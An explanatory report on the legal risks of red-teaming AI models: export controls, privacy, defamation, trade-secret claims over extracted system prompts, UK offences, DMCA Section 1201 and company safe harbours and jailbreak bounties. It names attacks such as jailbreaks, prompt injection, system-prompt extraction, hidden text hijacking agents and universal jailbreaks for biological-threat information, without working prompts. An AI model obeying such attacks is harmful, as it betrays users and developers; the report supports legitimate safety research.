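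Research results can also fall outside the EAR before publication. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) excludes fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely. The exclusion applies only if the researchers have accepted no restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A private bug bounty may put it at risk, because participants agree in writing to keep all their findings confidential.

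ITAR gives less freedom. It also exempts information in the public domain, but simply posting information on the internet is not among the listed ways to put it there. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, which covers both rules, lists ways that include bookshops, libraries, open conferences in the United States and public release "after approval" by the responsible government department. The State Department has long maintained that a person needs authorisation before making controlled technical data public for the first time. ITAR's exemption for fundamental research covers accredited American universities, so an independent red-teamer cannot use it.

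European rules also exclude information in the public domain, but it is unclear whether that covers publishing something for the first time. In 2012 the Netherlands required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing work on how bird flu could spread between mammals. He got the licence, and a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence. A European tester with unpublished biological findings therefore has less certainty than an American one whose work falls under the EAR.

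It is also unsettled whether a developer exports something when its model replies to a foreign user. The Harvard Law Review raised this question in June 2026, after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

### Personal data, false accusations and company secrets

Testers sometimes get a model to repeat personal details from its training data. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, but most states let people sue over the publication of private facts that would be highly offensive and of no legitimate public concern. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to publishing a person's name or telephone number, even if neither is embarrassing. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that a regulator may fine an organisation only if it broke the GDPR intentionally or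 negligently.

The GDPR lets member states adjust its rules for academic expression. In the UK, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. However, the Data Protection Act 2018 gives a defence to people who reasonably believe that disclosing the data for academic publication is in the public interest. Researchers rarely need to rely on that defence, because they can replace most of the digits in a leaked telephone number and still show that the model leaked it.

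Publishing an output can also be defamation if it makes a false claim that damages someone's reputation. Suppose a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for a real accountant and a tester posts the answer. Someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it. In US law, a private person must usually prove at least negligence, and a public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A tester who posts the answer as an example of an error knows it is false. Saying so prominently protects the tester, because readers who know the accusation is invented will not think less of the accountant. Changing the name removes most of the remaining risk.

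The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023 because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had not published the accusation, so the ruling does not settle whether someone who publishes such an accusation is liable. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific and academic journals unless the publisher acted with malice, but this protection does not cover blog posts.

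Publishing a model's outputs could expose a developer's trade secrets. Testers often get models to reveal their system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies give them. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had extracted OpenEvidence's system prompt and stolen trade secrets. US law lets people discover a trade secret by reverse engineering but not by improper means such as deception. It is unclear whether tricking a chatbot counts as deception. Publishing one revealing sentence is less risky than posting the entire prompt.

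### British offences on terrorist information and hacking tools

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 applies before publication, because it forbids collecting, recording or possessing information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism and, since 2019, viewing it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. The House of Lords held in 2009 that the defendant must know they have the document and what kind of information it contains, and that the information must by its nature call for an explanation. A jailbroken model's instructions for making a bomb would probably meet that last test, while a street map would not.

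A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the 2019 reform stated that academic research and journalism can provide one. Once a defendant offers evidence of the excuse, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence protects a university team with a written research plan better than an unaffiliated hobbyist, who may have to explain why testing a chatbot at home was research. A separate offence in the Terrorism Act 2006 covers distributing material useful to terrorists, either with intent to assist them or while reckless about whether it will. Recklessness is easier to prove than the intent or knowledge that American prosecutors must show under section 842(p).

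The Computer Misuse Act also restricts the supply of hacking tools. Under section 3A, it is an offence to supply an article intending it to be used in a computer offence, or believing that it is *likely* to be. An article can be a program or any electronic data, so a text file of prompts could count. The maximum sentence is two years, and there is no research exception. Whether the offence covers ordinary jailbreaks again depends on whether jailbreaking a hosted model is unauthorised access. A prompt that makes a model write working ransomware carries a more direct legal risk, since people could use the ransomware to attack other computers.

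The word "likely" creates a difficulty for anyone who publishes openly, because security tools are useful to both defenders and attackers, and a researcher who posts one may well expect some criminals to download it. Under guidance for England and Wales, prosecutors should consider whether someone developed the tool mainly for crime and whether it has widespread legitimate uses. This reduces the practical risk to researchers but does not change the offence.

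### How far free speech protects the publisher

The First Amendment protects much dangerous information. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of "revengeance" at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. An article reporting that a chatbot gives out poison recipes, and arguing that this is a scandal, falls far short of that standard.

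Instructions fit the *Brandenburg* test less well, because they can explain how to do something without urging anyone to do it. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a book of detailed advice on contract killing. A murderer followed much of it in killing three people in Maryland, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not prevent them from suing for aiding and abetting murder. The publisher later settled.

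The case was unusual because Paladin conceded, so that the judges could decide the free-speech question, that it had intended criminals to use the book and had helped this killer. A red-teamer would not concede either point. The court also recognised that the First Amendment may prevent liability where a publisher merely foresees or knows that somebody could misuse the information. *Rice* is therefore a real threat to someone who sells jailbreaks to criminals, but it is unlikely to reach a researcher who reports a flaw. The risk would be greater for a researcher who adds shopping advice and tips for avoiding the police.

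Courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers responsible for accidents. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A reader injured while following a published model output would have similar difficulty suing, especially if the researcher had warned that the output was unreliable.

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is the main precedent for people who publish attack code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government's export rules required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court held, two to one, that its source code was protected expression and that the licensing system gave officials too much power to stop publication in advance. A researcher could make the same argument if officials demanded approval before the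 release of a jailbreak script.

This well-known precedent carries limited weight because the appeals court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules before any new decision. The original judges had also limited their reasoning to source code that cryptographers used to exchange ideas. A script that sends thousands of prompts to a model performs a function as well as expressing ideas, and courts have allowed more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. The separate US ban on distributing tools that bypass copyright locks rests on that distinction.

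If a tester publishes in breach of a non-disclosure agreement, a First Amendment defence will probably fail. The First Amendment restrains government, and in 1991 the US Supreme Court allowed a source to sue newspapers that had promised him confidentiality and then printed his name. In Europe, the right to free expression is expressly subject to limits for national security and the rights of others, so courts weigh each restriction against its purpose.

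### Releases edited on legal advice

Outside lawyers assessed whether publishing *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) complied with US export controls (ITAR and the EAR). The paper introduced more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions that measure whether a model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The team also asked experts to flag sensitive questions and removed every one they flagged. For biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay, two further experts checked each question. The paper does not attribute any particular deletion to the lawyers.

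The MHJ jailbreak dataset, released later in 2024, leaves out some material because it is under export control. Both WMDP and MHJ kept most of their research value. WMDP's questions measure knowledge without amounting to a recipe, and other researchers can still use MHJ's prompts to test whether a model resists the same attacks.

Legal uncertainty has prevented some child safety testing itself. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani in 2025 that the organisation would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Thorn cannot keep the illegal images, so when one of its detection models performs badly, its engineers must wait for feedback from partners with authority to hold the images. The Tech Coalition's July 2026 industry guidance, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, advises testers to imitate real offenders while staying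 within the law, but those two aims conflict for image models.

| Type of data | Main legal risk | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Making, holding or sending them is a serious crime | Do not generate them; test harmless stand-ins; promptly destroy or report an accidental image |
| Instructions for explosives, poisons or disease agents | US liability for violent intent or knowledge of a recipient's plan; UK liability for possession | Remove working details; keep a written research plan; refuse anyone who reveals a violent aim |
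| Nuclear weapon design | Disclosure of Restricted Data, even if a model worked it out | Do not publish it; take legal advice before sharing it |
| Technical information under export control | Unlicensed export, including to a foreign colleague in the same office | Have a specialist check it before any sharing; obtain a licence or approval where needed |
| Personal details | Privacy claims or a breach of data protection law | Redact them or use invented people |
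| False claims about real people | Defamation | Change the name and say clearly that the claim is false |
| Hidden system prompts | Trade secret or contract claims | Publish only the part needed to show the flaw |
| Working jailbreaks and attack code | UK law on hacking tools; US law on bypassing copyright locks | Give them to the developer first; restrict access to the working version |
| Success rates and harmless test questions | Usually only a breach of confidentiality | Check any agreement signed before the test |

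## Does legal risk deter researchers, and what did the US Copyright Office decide?

Some researchers hold back from testing AI models or publishing what they find. The evidence is mostly informal, and it suggests that they worry more about losing an account than about being sued. The main attempt to change copyright law for them was a proposed exemption from Section 1201 for AI research. The US Copyright Office rejected it in October 2024, largely because the harms that researchers described came from companies' control over their own services rather than from Section 1201.

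### What researchers reported in 2024

Longpre and colleagues drew six themes from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who test AI models. A suspended account could end a researcher's other work, so many waited for someone else to test a model first and then copied their approach. As a result, important studies could start late or cover less. The paper also describes an incentive to choose safer subjects, such as mild prompts over offensive ones, or text over images.

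Researchers were also uncertain about publication. They disagreed on whether to warn a company first and whether to release prompts at all. Companies varied widely in how likely they were to answer a report. Cautious researchers often delayed disclosure, especially of their most sensitive findings, or shared too little for others to reproduce the work.

Researchers had two other complaints, which a promise not to sue would not resolve. They had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes. They also wanted to test the products that millions of people use, but rigorous work often requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies rarely give outsiders.

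The authors describe their sample as imperfect. Everyone in it had chosen to do safety research, so it excludes people who lacked access or stayed away for fear of liability. The paper could therefore understate deterrence. But the authors were campaigning for legal protection, and their list of themes does not show how many people shared each worry.

### Account suspensions at four companies

The authors knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many suspensions there were or what led to each.

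The paper describes one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. He had reported with Gary Marcus that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also banned his credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts.

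The paper also compared seven companies' policies. The table shows what it found about how the companies handled enforcement, along with the suspensions its authors knew about.

| Company and model | Gave users some reason for enforcement | Evidence of an appeals process | Known suspension of a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | No | None reported |
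| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | No | No | None reported |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | No | No | None reported |

Three of the four companies with known suspensions had some kind of appeals process. The paper found no information on how they decided appeals or whether they restored accounts once they learned the work was research. All these policies date from early 2024, and the companies have since replaced most of the models.

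Midjourney had also added a warning to its terms that if customers knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues regard this as an attempt to deter research into copyright. But the warning is about infringement, and a researcher could reasonably argue that testing for copied images doesn't infringe.

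### How strong is the evidence of deterrence?

Contract terms have not stopped this research. The same paper cites about 20 studies that attacked released models, and many of the techniques broke the terms of popular services. It adds that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

The terms may have affected which models people tested. Most of the research concerned Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's products. Researchers can download Llama and attack it on their own computers, without an account that could be suspended. But downloading a model also lets them examine its internals, so Llama's popularity does not by itself show that the terms deterred them from testing other models.

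Computer security offers somewhat better evidence. In a survey published in 2016 by a working group of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them working with a company to disclose a flaw. The question was hypothetical and concerned flaws in ordinary software rather than AI models.

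One of the clearest cases of legal risk deterring researchers involved Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to break its digital watermarks, which were meant to prevent copying. Edward Felten of Princeton University and his colleagues succeeded, but they gave up the prize money because accepting it would have required them to keep their methods secret. When they prepared to present a paper in April 2001, the group warned them by letter that they could face legal action under the Act. They withdrew the paper, although no court had ruled against them, and presented it four months later, after the industry had said it would not sue.

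New laws could also affect researchers indirectly. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills regulate developers, and none includes a safe harbour for security research done with AI. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. This would give developers a reason to block more security requests, including those from people looking for flaws to fix.

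### What Section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumvention includes decrypting a work, or bypassing or disabling its protection, without the copyright owner's authority. Congress passed the law in 1998, when film and music companies feared that people would make perfect digital copies and spread them widely.

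Some AI research easily fits this description. For example, a researcher might break the encryption on a phone's AI model to study it. The model's software is probably a copyrighted computer program, and the researcher would be decrypting it without the owner's authority.

The legal ban on bypassing access controls for copyrighted works is much harder to apply to jailbreaking a hosted chatbot. The tester wants an answer, and an answer written entirely by a machine probably has no copyright, because US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025. A filter that blocks such an answer therefore does not obviously control access to a copyrighted work. A developer would have a better argument if the jailbreak revealed a system prompt that its employees had written.

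The developer's most useful precedent may be a 2010 ruling about the computer game *World of Warcraft* from the federal appeals court that covers California. Blizzard, which makes the game, used a program called Warden to detect and shut out bots, which play the game automatically. Another company sold a bot called Glider that avoided detection. The court held that Warden controlled access to the game's live sights and sounds, and that selling Glider violated Section 1201 even though Glider's users had not infringed Blizzard's copyright. An AI company could compare its filter to Warden. The tester would answer that Blizzard had created and owned the game world, while a chatbot's answer may have no owner.

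The possible damages partly explain why the law worries researchers. Instead of proving a financial loss, a successful claimant can choose an award of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted 300 successful jailbreaks as separate acts, the award would be between $60,000 and $750,000. The court could reduce it for someone who had no reason to think they were breaking the law. A violation is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

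### The separate ban on distributing tools

Someone who publishes a method has to consider another part of Section 1201. It forbids people to make, offer or provide technology that meets any one of three conditions:

- its main purpose is circumvention;
- it has little commercial use apart from circumvention;
- the supplier markets it for circumvention.

Temporary exemptions cannot lift the ban on distributing circumvention tools. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt some uses of copyrighted works, but the statute limits those exemptions to the act of circumvention. A researcher could therefore have permission to bypass an access control and still violate the law by posting the program used to do it. Permanent exceptions for some encryption research and security testing allow limited development and sharing of tools, but they have conditions. The security testing exception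 requires authorisation from the computer's owner or operator.

The leading case on publication concerned DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. The hacker magazine *2600* posted it online and linked to copies elsewhere. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order banning both the posting and the links, because the code also performed a function.

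Academic writing carries less legal risk. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for bypassing technical locks. He sued to challenge Section 1201, and the government conceded that the book would not violate the law's ban on circumvention tools. A federal appeals court relied on that concession in 2022 when it refused him a preliminary injunction. The same court rejected a broader free-speech challenge to the law in 2024.

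Publishing a paper that explains why a jailbreak works therefore carries less risk than releasing a program that produces jailbreaks on demand. Even the program would violate this ban only if jailbreaking counts as circumvention. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered whether several common jailbreaking techniques do.

### The 2023–24 petition for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for permission to bypass technical protections on generative AI models to study their biases. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported that the Office invited comments that October on seven proposed classes of exemption, including this one, which the Office called Class 4.

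Supporters soon asked for a broader exemption. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research, wanted it to cover research into AI "trustworthiness", which includes safety problems besides bias. OpenPolicy, a policy advisory company, suggested extending it beyond generative AI to other AI systems.

The proposal had support within government. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office in support of research into bias and other harmful outputs, according to Cohen in *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*. The Justice Department also supported protecting people who test generative AI for bias, HackerOne (2025) reported.

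Opponents said the proposal was too broad and rested on a "sparse, undeveloped record", according to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*. They also objected to what they saw as a late attempt to stretch the existing security research exemption to cover AI models. The Hacking Policy Council replied that the proposal covered only computer programs and good-faith research done under set conditions, and that existing exemptions had similar limits.

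Both sides appeared at a hearing on 17 April 2024. The transcript from the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) lists speakers from HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, along with Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT. Opponents included a coalition of copyright owners and the organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. No speaker represented a leading AI developer, although the dispute was about those developers' safeguards.

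### Why the Register recommended refusal

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, advises the Librarian on each proposal. Petitioners must show that Section 1201 is harming lawful uses of a type of copyrighted work, or probably will within the next three years. Showing that the research is valuable or that researchers face other obstacles is not enough.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that they had not met this test. The harms in the record came from AI companies' control of their platforms, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Office's general counsel, Suzanne Wilson, said staff had examined each alleged harm and found that an exemption would not fix it. For example, an exemption would not have restored a suspended account, because the company could still enforce its terms of service.

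This reasoning fits what Longpre and colleagues had found. Their paper described account suspensions and restrictive contracts. It cited the petition itself and earlier problems in computer security to show that Section 1201 mattered, but it did not identify an AI company that had used the law against a researcher.

However, the absence of lawsuits does not prove that the law has no effect, because someone who drops a project after advice from a university lawyer usually leaves no public evidence. The Register had to consult NTIA, which favoured an exemption and devoted about 14 pages of its letter to the proposal (NTIA, 2024). The Register disagreed, as she has with NTIA on some earlier proposals.

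The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended more than two dozen exemptions, compared with two in the first round in 2000. The Office approved new or wider exemptions, at least in part, in four of the seven proposed classes, including one for repairing commercial food equipment. It emphasised that a refusal was not a judgment on the merits of the activity, and noted that Congress or other agencies could act. The Library of Congress (2024) adopted these recommendations in a rule that took effect on 28 October 2024.

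### Why advocates called it a partial win

The Hacking Policy Council had also asked the Office whether common testing techniques violated Section 1201 at all. The groups that had lost the petition were pleased with the Register's discussion of this question. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reported her view that jailbreak prompts and prompt injection (placing instructions in a model's input so that it follows them instead of its original ones) do not by themselves violate the section. According to the Center, which runs the Council, the same was true of opening a new account after testing had led to a ban.

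An older case helps explain this view. In 2004 a federal trial judge in New York held that logging into a competitor's website with someone else's password was not circumvention. The company that did so had no right to use the password, but it had not bypassed the login system, which had worked as designed. Similarly, someone who opens a new account goes through the normal sign-up process, and a jailbreaker types into the same box as every other customer.

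The Register's interpretation could help people who publish methods more than the exemption they were refused would have. An exemption would have freed them only from the ban on bypassing safeguards, not from the ban on distributing tools. If a jailbreak is not circumvention, a script that writes jailbreaks is not a circumvention tool, and neither ban applies. Researchers would get the full benefit only if a court accepted the Register's view.

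Courts do not have to accept the Register's view. She expressed it in advice about exemptions, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general rule that judges should defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A judge might still find her reasoning persuasive, because the Office knows the statute well. A researcher who relied on her published view would also have a good argument for lower damages.

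HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* said the decision lowered legal risk but fell short of the full protection advocates had sought. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, went further, telling Alger (2024) that good-faith researchers could now use the listed techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". HackerOne's description is more accurate because a court could disagree with the Register.

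The decision also concerned only Section 1201, so opening a new account after a ban still carries a risk under the CFAA, and a jailbreak can still breach the terms of service. The Register's view doesn't help someone who breaks the encryption on a model stored on a phone, because this has little in common with typing a prompt. An exemption would have helped most with this kind of work.

### The next round of exemptions

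The tenth round of exemptions is under way, and its results will apply from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due by 24 August 2026. A refused proposal does not carry over automatically, so an AI exemption can succeed in this round only if someone petitioned for it again by that date.

On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced its proposed rule, which groups the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, including a contested renewal about repairing medical devices. The *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* names only one class in its summary, on repair, and does not mention AI research. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March.

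The Copyright Office intends to renew every existing exemption covered by a petition except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider as a new request. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Specter asked the Office to keep the exemption for good-faith security research.

That exemption covers a program running on a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, so it could protect someone who breaks a technical lock on a phone's AI model to investigate a security flaw. It would not clearly protect someone who did the same to look for racial bias. If the program runs on someone else's computer, as a hosted chatbot does, the exemption requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, which independent testers usually do not have.

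Any new petition for AI research would need stronger evidence that Section 1201 itself is the obstacle. Useful evidence would include a letter from a developer threatening to sue a tester under the section, or testimony from a researcher who abandoned a study of an encrypted model on legal advice.

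## What can an AI company promise researchers?

An AI company can promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and not to close their accounts. It can also authorise the testing in advance, which makes a hacking charge harder to prove. Its promises do not bind prosecutors or other companies. Some developers have offered parts of this protection for jailbreak research, but Stanford HAI found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

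### The legal commitment

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues drafted two voluntary commitments for AI companies, one legal and one technical. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies to adopt such protections. Many companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023, in looser terms, to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but Stanford HAI called their progress uneven.

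Under the legal commitment, a company would neither bring nor threaten legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The ban on threats matters because a warning letter was enough to make Edward Felten's team withdraw their paper in 2001. Four clauses fill in the details:

- The company will not claim that the research violated Section 1201.
- It considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws.
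- It waives any of its terms that would forbid the research, but only for that research.
- If someone else takes the researcher to court, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

The CFAA clause is probably the most valuable, because authorising a test removes much of the case against the tester. Without the waiver, a company that gave up its hacking claim could still sue for breach of contract, a claim LinkedIn won against hiQ.

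The promise to speak up for a researcher is weaker. None of the four clauses obliges the company to pay a researcher's legal costs, although the paper's abstract describes the proposal as "indemnifying" safety research, a word that to lawyers usually means covering someone's losses.

Both commitments would apply to any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids. A tester who got a chatbot to write hate speech would have the same protection as one who found a way into other people's accounts. Most of the safe harbours that AI companies offered in early 2024 protected only security research.

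### The technical commitment

Under the technical commitment, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It could not restrict a study on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests. It would run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals. Researchers whose accounts it restricted could appeal, and it would restore any accounts it had wrongly penalised.

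A promise of "reasonable efforts" is weaker than the promise not to sue, and automated checks for misuse will still sometimes flag researchers by mistake. In practice, much of the protection would come from reviewing individual accounts. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to organise these reviews.

A company could promise to let universities, nonprofits or a public body decide which researchers get access before they start work. Each of these organisations would get its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to its social media data. The paper acknowledges that a company could undermine this system by choosing very few partners or leaving out its critics.

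The other is to review an account after the company has flagged it. Researchers would register their plans in advance, giving their affiliation, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics they intended to test. The company would then check whether:

- the account belongs to someone at a recognised research institution;
- the forbidden requests match the registered plan;
- the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.

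The company could suspend the account of a researcher who has not registered a plan. A registered researcher could appeal a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, within a fixed period such as 30 days.

The affiliation check would exclude some of the people the proposal is meant to help. The paper lists no institution for Reid Southen, the artist whose Midjourney suspensions it describes. He might have needed a university or nonprofit to sponsor him.

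Keeping an account open also does not turn off the company's filters. Stanford HAI would extend the protection to rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send, but a filter could still block every forbidden request. Researchers could then test the filter but not find out how the model would answer without it.

### What researchers would owe in return

Researchers could test only the systems the policy covers and would have to report flaws promptly. They could not disrupt the service, destroy data or deliberately look at other people's information. If a flaw exposed such information, they would have to stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

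Researchers would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period after the report, usually 90 days. Someone who reported a jailbreak on 1 March could publish on 30 May. Because the period starts with the report, a company could not delay publication indefinitely by failing to fix the flaw. Details that are illegal for anyone to release would stay confidential after the period ends.

### HackerOne's framework

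On 20 January HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can adopt. It resembles the legal commitment drafted two years earlier. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it and to grant researchers a limited exemption from its terms of service. The organisation also agrees to support researchers if a third party takes action against them over authorised work. HackerOne's announcement did not mention suspended accounts or appeals.

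The company already had a 2022 statement for security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. Its definition of good faith closely follows the Justice Department's, so it leaves the same gap for AI. According to HackerOne's guide, the AI version also covers probing a model's behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness problems.

HackerOne's guide also sets standards for both kinds of safe harbour. Protection should begin when the research does, so that testers are covered before they submit a report. A company should not withdraw protection retroactively after a disagreement, or decide alone whether someone acted in good faith.

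Adopting the statement does not change which systems an organisation allows people to test. This could matter to red-teamers who send prompts by script. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a keyword search by the maker of an automated hacking tool, covered the policies of 590 HackerOne programmes. It classed 131 as banning automated tools and only two as explicitly allowing them. Most of the bans were probably written for website scanners, but a company could apply them to automated jailbreaking too.

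There is little public evidence of who has adopted the AI statement. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but the entry for the AI safe harbour is blank in its record of Anthropic's bug bounty policy from May 2026. This suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic had not adopted the statement. When Johnson reported on the launch, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

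Uptake of the older statement, the Gold Standard, may suggest how quickly the new one will spread. pwnkit found that 171 of the 590 programmes (29%) had adopted the Gold Standard about four years after its launch. HackerOne now switches it on by default for new programmes, but organisations have to select the AI version themselves.

### What the leading developers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all pay for reports of some security flaws, but their public bounties generally exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI explained in its 2024 bounty rules that model safety problems do not suit a scheme that pays for each bug, because they are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly and often take substantial research to fix.

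A company can refuse to pay for jailbreaks and still promise not to sue over them. OpenAI's 2024 rules, for example, offered no reward for jailbreaks but extended the safe harbour to "model issues research" that followed the policy. OpenAI had widened its protection after reading an early draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues. In June 2026 OpenAI's disclosure page still referred researchers to the bounty programme for detailed rules.

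The table compares the five companies. Its entries for Google and Meta rely partly on older comparisons, and both companies may have changed their terms since.

| Company | Scope | Who judges good faith | Account protection | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal promise covers security flaws and research on model issues (2024 rules) | Rules of engagement do not reserve the decision to OpenAI | Authorises testing under the rules, but they do not mention suspended accounts | After OpenAI's approval, which it aims to give within 90 days |
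| Anthropic | Security flaws; jailbreaks are outside the public bounty | Anthropic alone | None in the public policy; members of its private jailbreak bounty get a separate way to reach the model | After written confirmation, with no deadline |
| Google | Some attacks on models, such as extracting training data, but not jailbreaks (2025) | Unclear | No appeals process in 2024 | Asks for reasonable notice first |
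| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, including extraction of training data (2025) | Meta alone (2024) | No appeals process in 2024 | Asks for reasonable time to fix the flaw first |
| xAI | Pays for security flaws; takes jailbreak reports by email | No legal promise to apply | None | Security page sets no rule |

The descriptions of Google's and Meta's bounties come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). xAI offers researchers the least. Under the terms on its security page, they take part at their own risk and can recover no more than $200 from the company.

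Anthropic's position is less clear. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* contains a promise not to take legal action, but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Yet as of July 2026, the company still invited people to email it about jailbreaks. Anyone who does may be sending Anthropic evidence that they broke its usage policy. A lawsuit would be unlikely, and a court might treat the invitation as consent, but a written promise would be more reassuring.

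The policy's other conditions also suit testing for break-ins better than testing for jailbreaks. Researchers must test only to find a vulnerability and report it to Anthropic, and they must not keep any data they collect. These rules protect customers if someone gets into a database. But a red-teamer who followed them literally would have to delete the model's answers, which are the evidence for any published success rate.

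In 2024 Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise. Testers had to report any harmful outputs immediately and use them only to document the attack responsibly.

In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws. It covers hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time, and ways of evading an account ban. It excludes general jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

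### Confidentiality in jailbreak bounties

Companies usually handle the most dangerous jailbreaks in private programmes, such as OpenAI's biosafety bounty. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and extracts detailed information about biological threats. Approved participants get free access to the model for authorised red-teaming, so they don't have to risk an ordinary account.

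Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. The test questions, details of the classifiers and information about the models are also confidential. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, share and publish whatever participants submit.

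There is a good case for keeping some of this secret, because the questions concern biological weapons and an attacker might adapt a universal jailbreak after the company had blocked the original version. But the agreement also covers findings that wouldn't help anyone attack the model. For example, if Anthropic took seven months to fix a jailbreak, the person who reported it would need permission to say so.

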